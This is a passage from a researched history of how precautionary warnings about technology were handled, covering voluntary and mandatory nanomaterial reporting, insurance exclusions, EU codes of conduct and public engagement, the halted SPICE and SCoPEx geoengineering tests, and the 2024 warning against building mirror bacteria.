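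Britain tried this approach first. From September 2006 its environment department, Defra, invited companies and universities to send in what they knew about the free nanoparticles they made or used. In their response on the Royal Society website, the academies supported the scheme, provided that it did not delay the research they had called for. Defra had already seen a sign of limited interest when it sent its draft plan to more than 120 organisations and received 37 replies.

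By April 2007 Defra had received six submissions to its voluntary reporting scheme and expected more (Bergeson, 2007, *Few Submissions Made Under UK’s Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). A year later the total was nine, with none from the latest quarter, and Defra was paying for a telephone survey to learn more about the companies (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). The scheme ended in September 2008 with eleven submissions, nine from industry and two from universities according to an ethics library's blog (CSEP Library, 2009).

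The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened its own scheme in January 2008 and worked harder to recruit. EPA staff approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and spoke at over 30 meetings. EPA asked participants in the basic part to submit existing information, and companies in the "in-depth" part to pay for new tests. By 8 December, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials, and four companies had agreed to join the in-depth part, according to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). Very few submissions contained toxicity studies.

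EPA then compared the submissions with two public lists of nanomaterials and products. Richard Denison, a scientist at the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, used the comparison in *Nano Confessions* to estimate that the 123 reported materials were just under 7 per cent of the more than 1,800 probably on sale.

That figure is only a rough guide. Many of the reported materials existed only for research, so the scheme covered an even smaller share of commercial materials. But EPA's larger total included materials from foreign suppliers that might never have reached the United States. The scheme covered 12 of the 14 materials that an international testing programme had chosen as representative, so EPA learned something about most of the common types. EPA could not tell whether any company had reported all its materials or only the ones it was willing to discuss.

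EPA called the scheme successful, but admitted that many of the gaps in safety data remained. It also concluded that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials", a remark that the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund quoted in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009).

### Why companies stayed away

A company that took part had to spend staff time on the paperwork and might reveal its recipes to competitors. Many participants marked parts of their submissions as confidential, which suggests secrecy mattered to them. A company that stayed out lost nothing, since it could still sell its materials, and it would benefit from its competitors' work if the submissions persuaded regulators that nanomaterials were safe.

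Testing also carried a legal risk for companies. Murphy and colleagues explain that someone injured by a cosmetic may have to prove that the maker knew or should have known of the danger. A bad test result could supply that proof. Ignorance is not a reliable defence, because a court may decide that the company should have tested. But a small company might still prefer a possible lawsuit in twenty years to a certain bill for toxicology tests now. Lawyers were already interested. Slides by the law firm Porter Wright (2009) reproduce an advertisement for a "carbon nanotube attorney".

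EPA could have given companies a stronger reason to report by preparing compulsory rules alongside the voluntary scheme. Companies would then have known that they would eventually have to report, and that early data might influence what the rules required. EPA's own advisory committee recommended this approach in 2005, but Denison, who sat on the committee, says that EPA ignored the advice. The problem extended beyond these two schemes. *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology* (Abbott, Marchant and Corley, 2012) reviewed eleven voluntary arrangements and found none that monitored participants closely or gave them strong reasons to comply.

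### From requests to legal duties

In January 2009, other governments moved toward mandatory reporting. France proposed that anyone who made, imported or sold nanoparticles should have to report their identity, quantity and use. California wrote to several dozen companies, universities and laboratories, giving them a year to hand over data on carbon nanotubes. Denison (2009), in *Nano reporting goes mandatory*, took these steps as a sign that the voluntary phase was ending.

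The change took most of the next decade. The French register opened in 2013, and anyone who handles at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial must declare it every year or face a fine. The European Union first required cosmetics companies to notify regulators about nanomaterials and to label them. In 2018 it amended REACH, its main chemicals law, so that companies registering a substance must also describe its nanoscale forms.

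In the United States, EPA first required makers of certain carbon nanotubes to notify it before starting a new use. It adopted a general reporting rule only in January 2017, eight years after its interim report. Companies must report a material once, using information they already have or can reasonably obtain, but they do not have to run tests. EPA therefore learns which companies make which materials, but the rule does not fill the gap in toxicology research.

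On the five-stage scale, the nanoparticle warning had now produced written rules with penalties. It is harder to show that practice has changed, because most of these rules require companies to report, and a company can describe its materials accurately every year without handling them more carefully. Bosso doubts that the United States will make deeper reforms without a crisis, because officials have fitted nanomaterials into decades-old chemicals laws.

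### The first insurance exclusion

On 24 September 2008 the Continental Western Group, an American insurer, announced that it would stop covering injury or damage from nanotubes and nanotechnology. According to Bergeson (2008), in *Insurance Company Will Exclude Nanotubes And Nanotechnology From Coverage*, the exclusion would start on 15 November, and the company wanted to avoid "unknown and unknowable risks". The company mentioned reports about workers inhaling nanotubes and the nanotubes' resemblance to asbestos fibres.

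The announcement came four months after the Edinburgh study, so the research may have prompted it. If so, insurers and scientists had influenced each other, since Swiss Re had urged scientists in 2004 to test nanoparticles and scientists' results then gave another insurer a reason to withdraw. Denison linked the announcement to Swiss Re at the time, in *Giving new meaning to the phrase “Insuring the safety of nanomaterials”*, but he offered no evidence that one insurer had followed the other.

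According to Technology Law Source's *First Commercial Insurance Exclusion for Nanotechnology* (2008), the exclusion applied to the "existence of" nanotechnology as well as its use or release. Computer chips have nanoscale parts, so a literal reading might have removed cover for claims unrelated to inhaling particles. Foresight Institute's *Insurance industry looking for more data on nanotechnology risks* reports that the notice later disappeared from the company's website.

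Gallozzi and Fischette (2016), in *Evolving Insurance Coverage for Nanotechnology Risks*, found that such exclusions had not become widespread and that ordinary policies did not mention nanotechnology. Most companies therefore still had silent cover.

Later model clauses were more precise. Murphy and colleagues reproduce one that excludes nanotechnology unless the policy leaves out occupational disease, counts legal costs towards its limit and pays only for claims made during the policy period. An insurer using it can keep covering sudden accidents without covering illnesses that appear decades later.

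### Did insurers push companies to report?

Some researchers hoped that insurers could do what the voluntary schemes had not. *Engineered nanomaterials* (2014) presents the insurance industry as an effective lobby for better risk management while regulation lagged. Murphy and colleagues go further and call insurance a "proxy regulator". In many countries a company can't legally employ people without liability cover, so an insurer could close a small manufacturer by refusing to cover it. Insurers could also offer lower premiums to companies that tested their materials or shared their data with the government.

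There is little sign that insurance exclusions led companies to join the reporting schemes. The British scheme had almost finished when the first exclusion appeared. The American scheme grew from 21 participants at the start of September 2008 to 29 in early December, and the exclusion was announced during that time. But EPA was still recruiting, and one insurer's decision is unlikely to explain eight new participants. Only four companies had agreed to the testing that an insurer would have found most useful.

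Over the following decade, several insurers added questions about nanomaterials to their application forms. But an insurer that pressed a large client too hard could lose the client to a competitor, so insurers were tempted to leave a poorly understood risk under general liability cover until claims appeared. Researchers built tools to help insurers assess nanomaterials, but most fell into disuse. By 2021, Murphy and colleagues were finding it harder to get senior insurance staff to discuss the subject.

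The reason was that the losses had not come. Murphy and colleagues knew of no employers' liability claim over engineered nanomaterials and no documented death or injury in two decades. Whether there had been no documented death or injury is open to dispute. In 2009 Song and colleagues described seven Chinese women who fell ill after spraying a paste containing nanoparticles in a badly ventilated workshop. Two of the women died. Other scientists replied that fumes from the paste could have caused the illness.

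Twenty quiet years are strong evidence against any common, fast-acting harm but weak evidence about diseases as slow as mesothelioma, because companies began selling nanotubes in quantity only in the 2000s. Victims might also struggle to prove what caused their illness, because a worker with lung disease has usually breathed traffic fumes and other dusts too. Murphy and colleagues worry that insurers have become complacent, and that a single serious incident could make them all withdraw at once. Many nanomaterial companies are too small to cover their own losses, so a sudden withdrawal could close them even if their own products were safe.

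### Safety research in the service of innovation

By the 2010s European officials were describing safety more as a way to make nanotechnology succeed than as a limit on it. Surber (2025), in *Too Enabling to Fail*, a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, examines the strain this creates. Governments have invested so much in nanotechnology, and promised so much growth from it, that they are reluctant to let it fail. They therefore fund safety research partly so that products can reach the market. Surber thinks that officials misunderstand the problem as a gap that more guidelines and assessment tools could fill, and that the growing number of tools has added to the uncertainty.

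Surber begins with a course in Barcelona in February 2020, where a European research project taught students to make their inventions more responsible. Surber's group started with a water filter made of nanofibres. After discussing what society and future customers might want, the group replaced the fibres with carbon nanotubes, which would make the filter clean itself. Surber objected, but the others were delighted, and the group passed. The example shows how an exercise in responsibility can lead people to choose a material whose safety is in doubt if they treat better performance as the main benefit to society, though one classroom exercise can't show how laboratories behave.

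American officials had been weighing safety against growth in a similar way. In their 2010 reply to Schneider, they called the risks "essentially theoretical" and set them against new products and jobs. Bosso notes that supporters of synthetic pesticides made the same argument in 1947. The 2026 budget proposal would cut the whole nanotechnology programme by 32 per cent from the previous year and spending on responsible development by 68 per cent, which suggests that growth takes priority over safety when money is short.

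## Codes of conduct and public engagement, 2004 to 2020

The reporting schemes and chemicals laws dealt mainly with companies that made or sold nanomaterials. For researchers, European officials relied on codes of conduct and public engagement (organised discussion of a technology with citizens). The European Commission, the EU's executive body, issued the most ambitious code in February 2008. Three years later, a survey of people involved in nanotechnology found that only about half had heard of it, and about a fifth said their organisation had adopted it.

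### What the European code asked for

The Commission outlined its plan in the European Commission's *Towards a Code of Conduct for Responsible Nanosciences and Nanotechnologies Research*, a consultation paper of 2007. The code would be voluntary, and the Commission would follow it in its own research policy. Ruggiu (2014), in *Responsibilisation phenomena*, reports that the paper started with three principles: precaution, inclusiveness and integrity. People who answered the consultation suggested others, including accountability, which later caused the most trouble. The European Commission's *A code of conduct for responsible nanosciences and nanotechnologies research* (2009) gives the final seven:

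| Principle | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| Meaning | Research that the public can understand and that serves people's well-being |
| Sustainability | No harm or threat to people, animals, plants or the environment, now or in the future |
| Precaution | Anticipating harm and taking proportionate precautions, while encouraging progress |
| Inclusiveness | Openness, and a part in decisions for everyone concerned |
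| Excellence | The best scientific standards |
| Innovation | Room for creativity and growth |
| Accountability | Researchers who answer for the effects of their work on present and future generations |

Some of the guidelines that followed were much more specific. Under the code, funders should ask for a risk assessment with every proposal and should not support research that could violate fundamental rights, such as work on artificial viruses able to cause disease. Until studies of long-term safety existed, researchers should avoid work that deliberately put nano-objects into the human body, food, toys or cosmetics. Read literally, that guideline would have delayed many trials of nanoparticle medicines, including trials that could have supplied some of the missing safety data.

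The code was a recommendation to national governments and carried no penalties. Governments were supposed to tell the Commission every year what they had done about it, and the Commission promised to revise it every two years. One of the Commission's directors thought the code was very likely "the most advanced existing model" for governing nanotechnology. National ministers were less enthusiastic. In September 2008 they invited governments and others to "take note" of it, and asked the Commission to consider Europe's competitiveness when revising it.

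### The objection to accountability

Under the accountability principle, researchers and their organisations should remain accountable for the social, environmental and health impacts of their work. Richard Jones, the physicist who writes the blog Soft Machines, asked how far scientists should answer for consequences they did not, and perhaps could not, foresee. The code did not specify, for example, what a chemist who published a way to separate clumped nanotubes would owe if a company used it twenty years later in a spray that injured its workers.

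Many French and German readers thought the translated clause implied legal liability, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on NanoCode, an EU-funded project that studied the code. Some governments and organisations would not reconsider the code unless the Commission first revised this principle. Ruggiu thinks the code's narrow scope made the clause seem more unfair, because the code covered research but not the companies that would manufacture and sell the results.

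NanoCode's team concluded that scientists should be accountable for good scientific practice, but not for what others later do with their work. This limit is sensible, though it could excuse a researcher who notices a danger and keeps quiet. The code already included a better-defined duty for that situation, a guideline that researchers should publicise validated findings on the biological effects of nano-objects, whether positive, negative or null. Such a duty would have mattered in the asbestos industry, where Turner Brothers' directors tried to suppress Richard Doll's results. But the argument about future generations drew attention away from the guideline.

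### Who had heard of the code

NanoCode's partners worked in eight European countries, Argentina, South Africa and South Korea. They sent an online questionnaire to people in research, industry, government and campaign groups, and 304 took part. Including those in interviews and focus groups, the project consulted more than 400 people. Only about half of those surveyed knew the code existed, and 21 per cent said their organisation had adopted it.

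These figures probably overstate awareness in ordinary laboratories, because the project chose people already involved in nanotechnology and its governance. In the Commission's own consultation in 2009 and 2010, a higher share of respondents, 19 of 49, said they applied the code, but people who had never heard of it were unlikely to respond.

Many people told NanoCode that they followed the principles "implicitly", through other rules. They may have been right, since most laboratories already had safety procedures and standards of scientific integrity. But the code gave no criteria for checking this, and CORDIS describes adopting the code without such criteria as lip service. Respondents liked the principles and wanted the code to stay voluntary, but many thought it needed incentives or penalties to have any effect.

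Governments did little to promote the code. Mantovani, Porcari and Azzolini (2010), in *Synthesis report on codes of conduct, voluntary measures and practices*, found that the countries most active in nanotechnology had policies resembling parts of it but generally neither adopted nor recommended it. The exception was the Netherlands, which planned to make compliance a condition of funding.

NanoCode's team recommended turning the code into a verifiable voluntary standard. They built the CodeMeter, a questionnaire with 23 questions, to score a laboratory against each principle and suggest improvements. They also listed stronger options, such as a blacklist or limiting public money to those who complied. The first revision was due in 2010, but in 2014 Ruggiu was still suggesting what a clearer version might contain.

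Some researchers who did read the code disagreed with how it described their job. In *The notion of ‘responsible development’ in new approaches to governance*, Kjølberg (2010) used the code to start conversations with nanotechnology researchers, a study she later published with Roger Strand. She sorted their reactions into six typical positions and drew three meanings of responsible research from them. In the first, the traditional view, scientists do good science and politicians decide how society uses it. In the second, which is closest to the code, scientists must also respond to society's questions and concerns. In the third, which Kjølberg added, researchers examine their own values and are willing to question the instructions that come with their role.

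Kjølberg knew some of the researchers as colleagues and presented composite positions to protect their identities, so the study shows the range of opinions but not how common each one was. It does suggest that better publicity would not have been enough, because a researcher who holds the traditional view can read the whole code and conclude that most of it is somebody else's job.

### Industry codes and the DuPont framework

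Companies wrote codes too. The German chemicals company BASF published one in 2004 with four principles, and later reported on its website how it carried out each one. It also held regular discussions with trade unions, churches, and consumer and environmental groups. The Royal Society, an investment firm and an industry association helped write Britain's Responsible Nano Code between 2006 and 2009. The code had seven principles for businesses but few concrete steps, and no public record shows how many businesses adopted it.

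In June 2007 the chemicals company DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund published a framework of about 100 pages for assessing a nanomaterial from manufacture to disposal. Under the framework, a company first describes the material and its intended use. It then sets out what is known about the material's hazards and how people or the environment could come into contact with it at each stage. If data are missing, the company should make a reasonable worst-case assumption or do more tests. It then decides how to control the risk, records its reasons and reviews the decision when new information arrives.

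A coalition of campaign groups and trade unions, including the ETC Group, urged everyone to reject the framework as a "public relations campaign". They argued that voluntary rules delay compulsory ones and keep the public out of decisions, and they wanted new laws specific to nanotechnology. About 70 groups had endorsed the coalition's principles by 2012.

The United States had no general reporting rule until 2017, which is consistent with the coalition's fear. But there is no good evidence that the framework caused the delay, and Richard Denison of Environmental Defense Fund was himself pressing for compulsory reporting. According to Environmental Defense Fund, the framework's list of basic safety data also informed an official international testing programme for nanomaterials. The coalition's other complaint was harder to answer, because a company could follow all 100 pages of the framework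 without asking anyone outside whether the product was worth making.

### Why people follow some rules and not others

The American guidelines of 1976 for recombinant DNA were also not law at first, yet researchers knew them and mostly obeyed them. Another comparison is the "risk register" that the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, required in a call for research on nanotechnology and the environment in about 2009.

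| Rule | What people had to do | Who checked | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA guidelines, 1976 | Use a specified grade of laboratory and bacterium for each type of experiment | A local safety committee and the funder | Possible loss of funding |
| DuPont framework, 2007 | Work through an assessment of each material | The company itself | None |
| European code, 2008 | Follow seven principles and a list of guidelines | Nobody | None |
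| British risk register, about 2009 | List possible harms and say who would deal with them | The funder's reviewers | A weaker application |

People are much more likely to read a rule if someone will ask whether they followed it, and they can answer only if the rule names a task. For most researchers, the European code met neither condition. Its guideline on risk assessments did name a task, but few funders put it on their application forms, so a researcher could go through a whole career without seeing it. Natural scientists in Denmark interviewed for *An Ethics of the System* (Davies, 2018) were likewise largely unaware of their country's more general code on research conduct, and indifferent to the value of such codes.

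Control over funding seems to matter more than who wrote the rule, though authorship may also play a part. Molecular biologists had asked for the DNA guidelines and helped write them, whereas European officials wrote the nanotechnology code, so researchers may have felt less attached to it. But officials also introduced EPSRC's risk register, and applicants still filled it in. Many found it useful for known hazards but less so for unexpected effects, and some added social scientists or public discussions to their projects to make up for this.

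Researchers may not have time to study the risks of their work, even when a funder asks them to. NanoNextNL, a Dutch research programme that ran from 2010 to 2016, required its doctoral students in the natural sciences to take training in assessing the risks and social effects of their work. The courses were popular. The organisers also hoped that students would do some research on these questions, but only a few enthusiasts managed to fit it into their doctorates.

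### Citizens' juries and focus groups

British officials had promised to consult the public on nanotechnology earlier than they had on GM crops. One method was the citizens' jury. Organisers recruit perhaps 12 to 25 people from different backgrounds, to avoid a jury made up of people who already feel strongly about the subject, as most respondents to "GM Nation?" probably did. Over several sessions, the jurors hear and question witnesses who disagree with one another, then write non-binding recommendations. A panel whose members have competing interests usually checks that the witnesses are chosen fairly.

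A jury is also too small to measure public opinion. Even a random sample of 20 people has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. A jury is useful because it shows what people think once they have had time to learn about a subject. This was an advantage with nanotechnology, since only 29 per cent of people in a 2004 British survey had heard of it.

NanoJury UK met in Halifax, in the north of England, in the summer of 2005. Its backers included Greenpeace, *The Guardian* and a nanotechnology research centre at the University of Cambridge. About 20 jurors heard evidence over several weeks. They asked for plain labels on products, safety tests that treated nanoparticles as new substances, and more openness about government research spending. The Royal Society had already called for much the same approach to testing, so it is hard to credit the jury with any later change in how nanoparticles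 were tested.

The Demos think tank and Lancaster University tried bringing the public and scientists together. *Governing at the Nanoscale* (Kearnes, Macnaghten and Wilsdon, 2006) describes five focus groups in London and Manchester that each met twice. In November 2005, 12 of the participants spent a day with 12 nanoscientists at the Natural History Museum in London. The two groups found a lot of common ground, and one scientist remarked, "I'm not as detached from the real world as I thought I was."

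The organisers wanted the public to be heard while it could still influence research priorities. But half of the scientists at the museum were doctoral students, and only one was a professor. Most of them probably had little say over what their laboratories studied, and even less over national budgets.

DEEPEN, an EU-funded project that ran from 2006 to 2009, held discussion groups in Britain and Portugal. In *Reconfiguring Responsibility*, Davies, Macnaghten and colleagues (2009) found that people made sense of nanotechnology through five familiar stories: be careful what you wish for, opening Pandora's box, messing with nature, being kept in the dark, and the rich getting richer while the poor get poorer. Toxicology could address parts of these worries, but not the concern about inequality. The scientists DEEPEN interviewed tended to leave such matters to ethicists and society, as did the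 researchers with the traditional view in Kjølberg's study.

A more limited exercise had the clearest effect on funding. In 2008 EPSRC held public workshops on medical uses of nanotechnology before it wrote a call for research proposals. Participants favoured devices that would help to prevent illness or detect it early. They were wary of devices that would diagnose and treat patients automatically, because these took control away from the patient. The council used these views in deciding what the call should emphasise. Unlike the museum meeting, the workshops came just before a decision, and their organiser controlled the money. But the council asked participants only to choose among medical applications, not whether to fund nanotechnology at all.

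### The French debate of 2009 and 2010

France's National Commission for Public Debate, an independent public body, planned 17 meetings on nanotechnology around the country between October 2009 and February 2010. Protesters shouted down speakers at several of them. The best-known opponents were Pièces et Main d'Œuvre, a group from Grenoble, where a large nanotechnology research complex had opened in 2006. Their slogan was "participer, c'est accepter" ("to take part is to accept"). The organisers restricted entry to later meetings, cancelled some and moved part of the discussion online.

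The protesters prevented other citizens from asking questions, including people who might have shared their doubts. But their objection to the timing was reasonable, since the state had already built laboratories and committed research money. Even the compulsory register of nanomaterials, the French policy that best answered public concern, can't be credited to the debate, because the government had proposed it nine months before the first meeting.

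### Was engagement meant to win consent?

Some British policy documents support the protesters' suspicion. *Nanotechnology and Public Engagement* (Davies, Kearnes and Macnaghten, 2010) quotes a 2004 government strategy that favoured early debate so that technologies would not be "held back by public scepticism". Many officials had taken this lesson from GM crops. If the aim is to prevent opposition, a discussion that ends in opposition has failed, however well informed the participants were.

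The same chapter also contains evidence for a more favourable view. When people had time to talk, they went beyond safety and asked who would benefit, who would be in control, and why the country needed this technology and not another. Britain's committee on GM releases had had no place for such questions. Officials can't fully control what people say in a discussion, so even one organised only to reassure the public can widen the debate.

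However, nobody had to answer the wider questions. The DEEPEN report criticised "mixed motives and confused practices" and called for citizens to deliberate about actual research programmes instead of imagined futures. *From Nano to Quantum*, a more recent article on the ethics of new technologies, revisits DEEPEN's criticism of a "conversational mode", in which citizens, researchers and policymakers could all discuss responsible development. Such discussions can go on indefinitely without anyone changing a budget. The consent theory therefore explains the limits of these exercises better than it explains what people said in them.

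### Responsible research and innovation

By the early 2010s the Commission was making these efforts part of a broader policy called responsible research and innovation (RRI), under which it asked projects in every field to consider social effects and involve the public from the start. In *The past and future of RRI* (2014), Arie Rip traces the idea to the early 2000s, when critics worried about nanotechnology's effects and its promoters worried that it would meet the kind of resistance biotechnology had. One of the first uses of the phrase was in 2008, in an EU-funded nanotechnology network that asked researchers and others to imagine how the field's governance might develop.

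Scholars usually described the policy in terms of four habits: anticipating effects, including other people, reflecting on one's own assumptions, and changing course in response. The Commission needed something easier to administer, so for Horizon 2020, its research programme of about €77 billion for 2014 to 2020, it used five "keys": public engagement, gender equality, science education, ethics and open access to results. All five are worthwhile, but they kept little of the original warning about nanotechnology that had led to the policy. A project could publish its papers free of charge and recruit more women without asking whether its product might hurt anyone.

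Every applicant had to complete an ethics self-assessment, and grant agreements required open access to published papers. Projects had to engage the public only if their call for proposals required it. The dedicated programme for science and society had €462 million, or about 0.6 per cent of the total budget.

Horizon 2020's results were stronger where it imposed obligations. A 2021 study for the Commission found that 83 per cent of the programme's scientific publications were openly available. Novitzky and colleagues reviewed responsible research and innovation across the programme in *Science* in 2020 and found that it had been adopted unevenly and remained marginal in most areas, partly because few people were sure what it meant. The contrast may exaggerate the difference in effort, because open access is much easier to count than reflection.

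National funders sometimes went further. EPSRC adopted a version of the four habits and expected the organisations it funded to respect them. In 2013, EPSRC and Britain's main funder of biological research invited bids for new research centres. Many applicants included separate plans for responsible innovation and brought in experienced social scientists.

Plans like these may change how a laboratory works or only how it writes grant applications. In interviews, Norwegian scientists in biotechnology and nanotechnology described how they coped with such requirements. Some did only what the rules required, some dismissed them, and others learned to use the expected language while disputing the policy. They were also under pressure to publish and to produce useful innovations, and these demands usually took priority. When Horizon Europe replaced Horizon 2020 in 2021, the Commission kept open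 access as a requirement but ended the separate programme for science and society.

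## Climate engineering and mirror life: research halted in advance, 2010 to 2026

In 2011 EPSRC, the British funder that had asked nanotechnology applicants for a risk register, delayed an outdoor experiment in a climate project it was funding. The researchers wanted to pump about two bathfuls of water into the air over an empty field. Nobody thought the water would hurt anyone, but critics objected to what the experiment might lead to. A warning acts as a veto when it stops research before anyone has shown that the research itself is harmful. In December 2024 a group of biologists asked for a much broader halt. They wanted everyone to give up the goal of building organisms from mirror-image molecules, which nobody would be able to do for at least another ten years.

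### SPICE: a test that was safe but not approved

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The usual proposal is to imitate the effect of volcanic eruptions. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the resulting haze cooled the Earth by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. In 2010 the countries in the UN Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to hold off on large-scale climate engineering, except for small scientific studies.

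One such study was SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a £1.6 million project at four British universities. According to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, the team wanted to find good reflective particles, model their effects and test a way of delivering them. For the test, they planned to hang a kilometre-long hose from a balloon and pump water up it.

EPSRC had made the test subject to a "stage gate", a review the team had to pass first. Slides on the US National Academies website list the criteria. The reviewers met in June 2011 and agreed that the test was safe and legal. They wanted the team to do more work on explaining its purpose, keeping later uses under review, and finding out what the public thought.

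That September, more than 50 organisations signed a letter asking the government to cancel the test. The ETC Group, which had campaigned against nanoparticles, called the test a "Trojan hose". EPSRC postponed the test the same month but didn't cancel it. The letter can't have been the only reason for the delay, since the reviewers had already found the gaps.

A patent then made it harder to end the delay and to present the test as pure research. Before anyone proposed SPICE, Peter Davidson, a consultant, had applied for a patent on the balloon technology with Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the SPICE team, and one of Hunt's colleagues. The funders knew about it when they awarded the grant, The Conversation reports, and nobody suggested that the applicants had acted improperly. But the project's leader, Matthew Watson, told The Engineer (*Cancellation for field study in climate-change project*)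 that the team heard the details only a year into the project, which caused many members "significant discomfort".

The team cancelled the test in May 2012 and continued the rest of the project. Watson (2012) explained that postponing the test meant cancelling it, because it was supposed to supply data for computer models before the project ended. On the delay, Hunt told Physics World that the team could not spend the money without EPSRC's permission because "it's their money."

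### SCoPEx: an objection from the launch site

In Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), researchers planned to release up to about 2 kilograms of chalk dust from a balloon some 20 kilometres up, then fly back through the plume to see how the particles behaved. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo released more than seven billion times as much material by weight. The first flight, planned for June 2021 over Kiruna in northern Sweden, was meant to test the equipment and would not have released any material.

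Private donations and Harvard's own money paid for the work, so no public funder could impose a stage gate. Harvard instead appointed an advisory committee from outside the project to review its safety and social implications. The committee could recommend a delay but did not control the money.

In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people of northern Europe, wrote to the committee together with Swedish environmental groups. The council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* described the technology as carrying "risks of catastrophic consequences" and complained that the researchers had arranged the flight without consulting the Saami or the Swedish government. According to the council's *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard*, Harvard and the Swedish Space Corporation, which ran the launch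 site, jointly dropped the flight at the end of March. The advisory committee had recommended waiting until the researchers had talked to people in Sweden. The Harvard Crimson reported that David Keith, one of the project's leaders, considered moving the test to the United States. The test never took place, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

### Why critics objected to harmless tests

The critics were judging the technology that the tests were meant to advance. Reflecting sunlight does not remove carbon dioxide, so the warming it hides would return quickly if people stopped releasing particles, perhaps because of war or financial collapse. It could also shift rainfall, helping some countries and hurting others. And politicians might use the prospect of a quick fix as an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. A safety review of two bathfuls of water can't address any of these worries,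 though three of the five SPICE criteria went beyond safety and legality.

The researchers replied that a veto leaves everyone ignorant. After SPICE was cancelled, the science policy scholar James Wilsdon argued that the dilemmas of geoengineering could not be resolved without knowing more about what it involved. Gruener (2026) similarly complains in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that, six decades after the first papers, nobody can say whether the world could ever use stratospheric particles responsibly or should rule them out. Gruener's organisation, Reflective, has listed 45 research activities that it thinks would help to decide.

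This reply is right that the side effects are poorly understood, but it overstates how much the two tests would have revealed about them. SPICE would have shown how a long hose moves in the wind, and SCoPEx how chalk behaves in a small patch of air. Neither could have shown how years of reflecting sunlight would affect the monsoon. Still, critics who say that nobody understands the side effects have a weak case for opposing every attempt to study them.

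### What happened after the halts

Private companies are still pursuing solar geoengineering, although two university projects were stopped. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, releases sulphur dioxide from weather balloons and sells "cooling credits" to the public, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). Stardust Solutions, an American-Israeli company that three physicists founded in 2023, is developing its own reflective particles. Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, reports that the company hopes to sell to governments. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) describes plans for outdoor tests as early as April 2026 and notes that the UN agreement doesn't explicitly forbid small commercial experiments. Critics also complain that the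 company has not been open about its materials.

Government funding has also returned. In May 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including up to five small outdoor experiments. It required the researchers to publish an environmental assessment and consult local people before any outdoor test, so part of what the SPICE reviewers had asked for became a condition of funding.

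Local objections can still end a project. In 2024 researchers began spraying sea salt from a decommissioned aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how the salt might brighten clouds. Residents said nobody had consulted them, and the experiment quickly ended, as Marcus recounts in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*.

Researchers are divided. Hundreds have signed the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which calls for an end to public funding of such research. But Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a meeting in Reykjavik in October 2026 where more than 250 people spent three days discussing deliberate intervention in the climate. Many of them thought that cutting emissions was no longer enough. The vetoes delayed university experiments by a decade or more. Meanwhile, the most ambitious engineering moved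 to a company that answers to investors.

### How a mirror bacterium could do harm

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. Chemists can already make some of these molecules in mirror form, and drug companies like them because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of such reversed molecules, and somebody would have to build it because it could not evolve from existing life.

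In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explained why nobody should make mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. To make antibodies, for example, the body usually has to cut up a foreign protein and display the pieces, but experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut. Ordinary bacteria constantly leak through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria that got in the same way might survive and multiply until they killed the host. They would not need to be adapted to any particular species, so one strain might infect people, animals and plants.

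Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not eat them. Mirror bacteria would have trouble digesting much of the food around them, but some nutrients have no handedness, and *E. coli* can live on those alone.

Adamala and colleagues argued that mutation or human error could defeat a safeguard that made mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient not found in nature, and that a skilled person could remove the safeguard once a safe version of the bacteria existed. Doctors couldn't rely on existing drugs either. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that most antibiotics fit only molecules of the normal handedness. Even if chemists made new antibiotics, nobody could treat every wild plant and animal.

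### Why the warning of 2024 succeeded when one in 1992 had not

Scientists had already warned in *Science* in 1992 that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life", according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The US National Science Foundation still awarded two grants in 2019, worth nearly $4 million, to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells" (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

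The 2024 article had 38 authors, and a 299-page technical report accompanied it. Some of the authors had worked towards mirror cells, and Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* names the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay among those who changed their minds. Adamala told Scientific American, in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that the qualities that had made mirror cells attractive, such as resistance to viruses that ruin industrial fermentation, were now "the reasons we're terrified". The microbiologist David Relman, another author, said the group had looked for a fatal flaw in its argument for several years without finding one, according to Stanford CISAC's *The Possible Peril of Engineered ‘Mirror Life’*.

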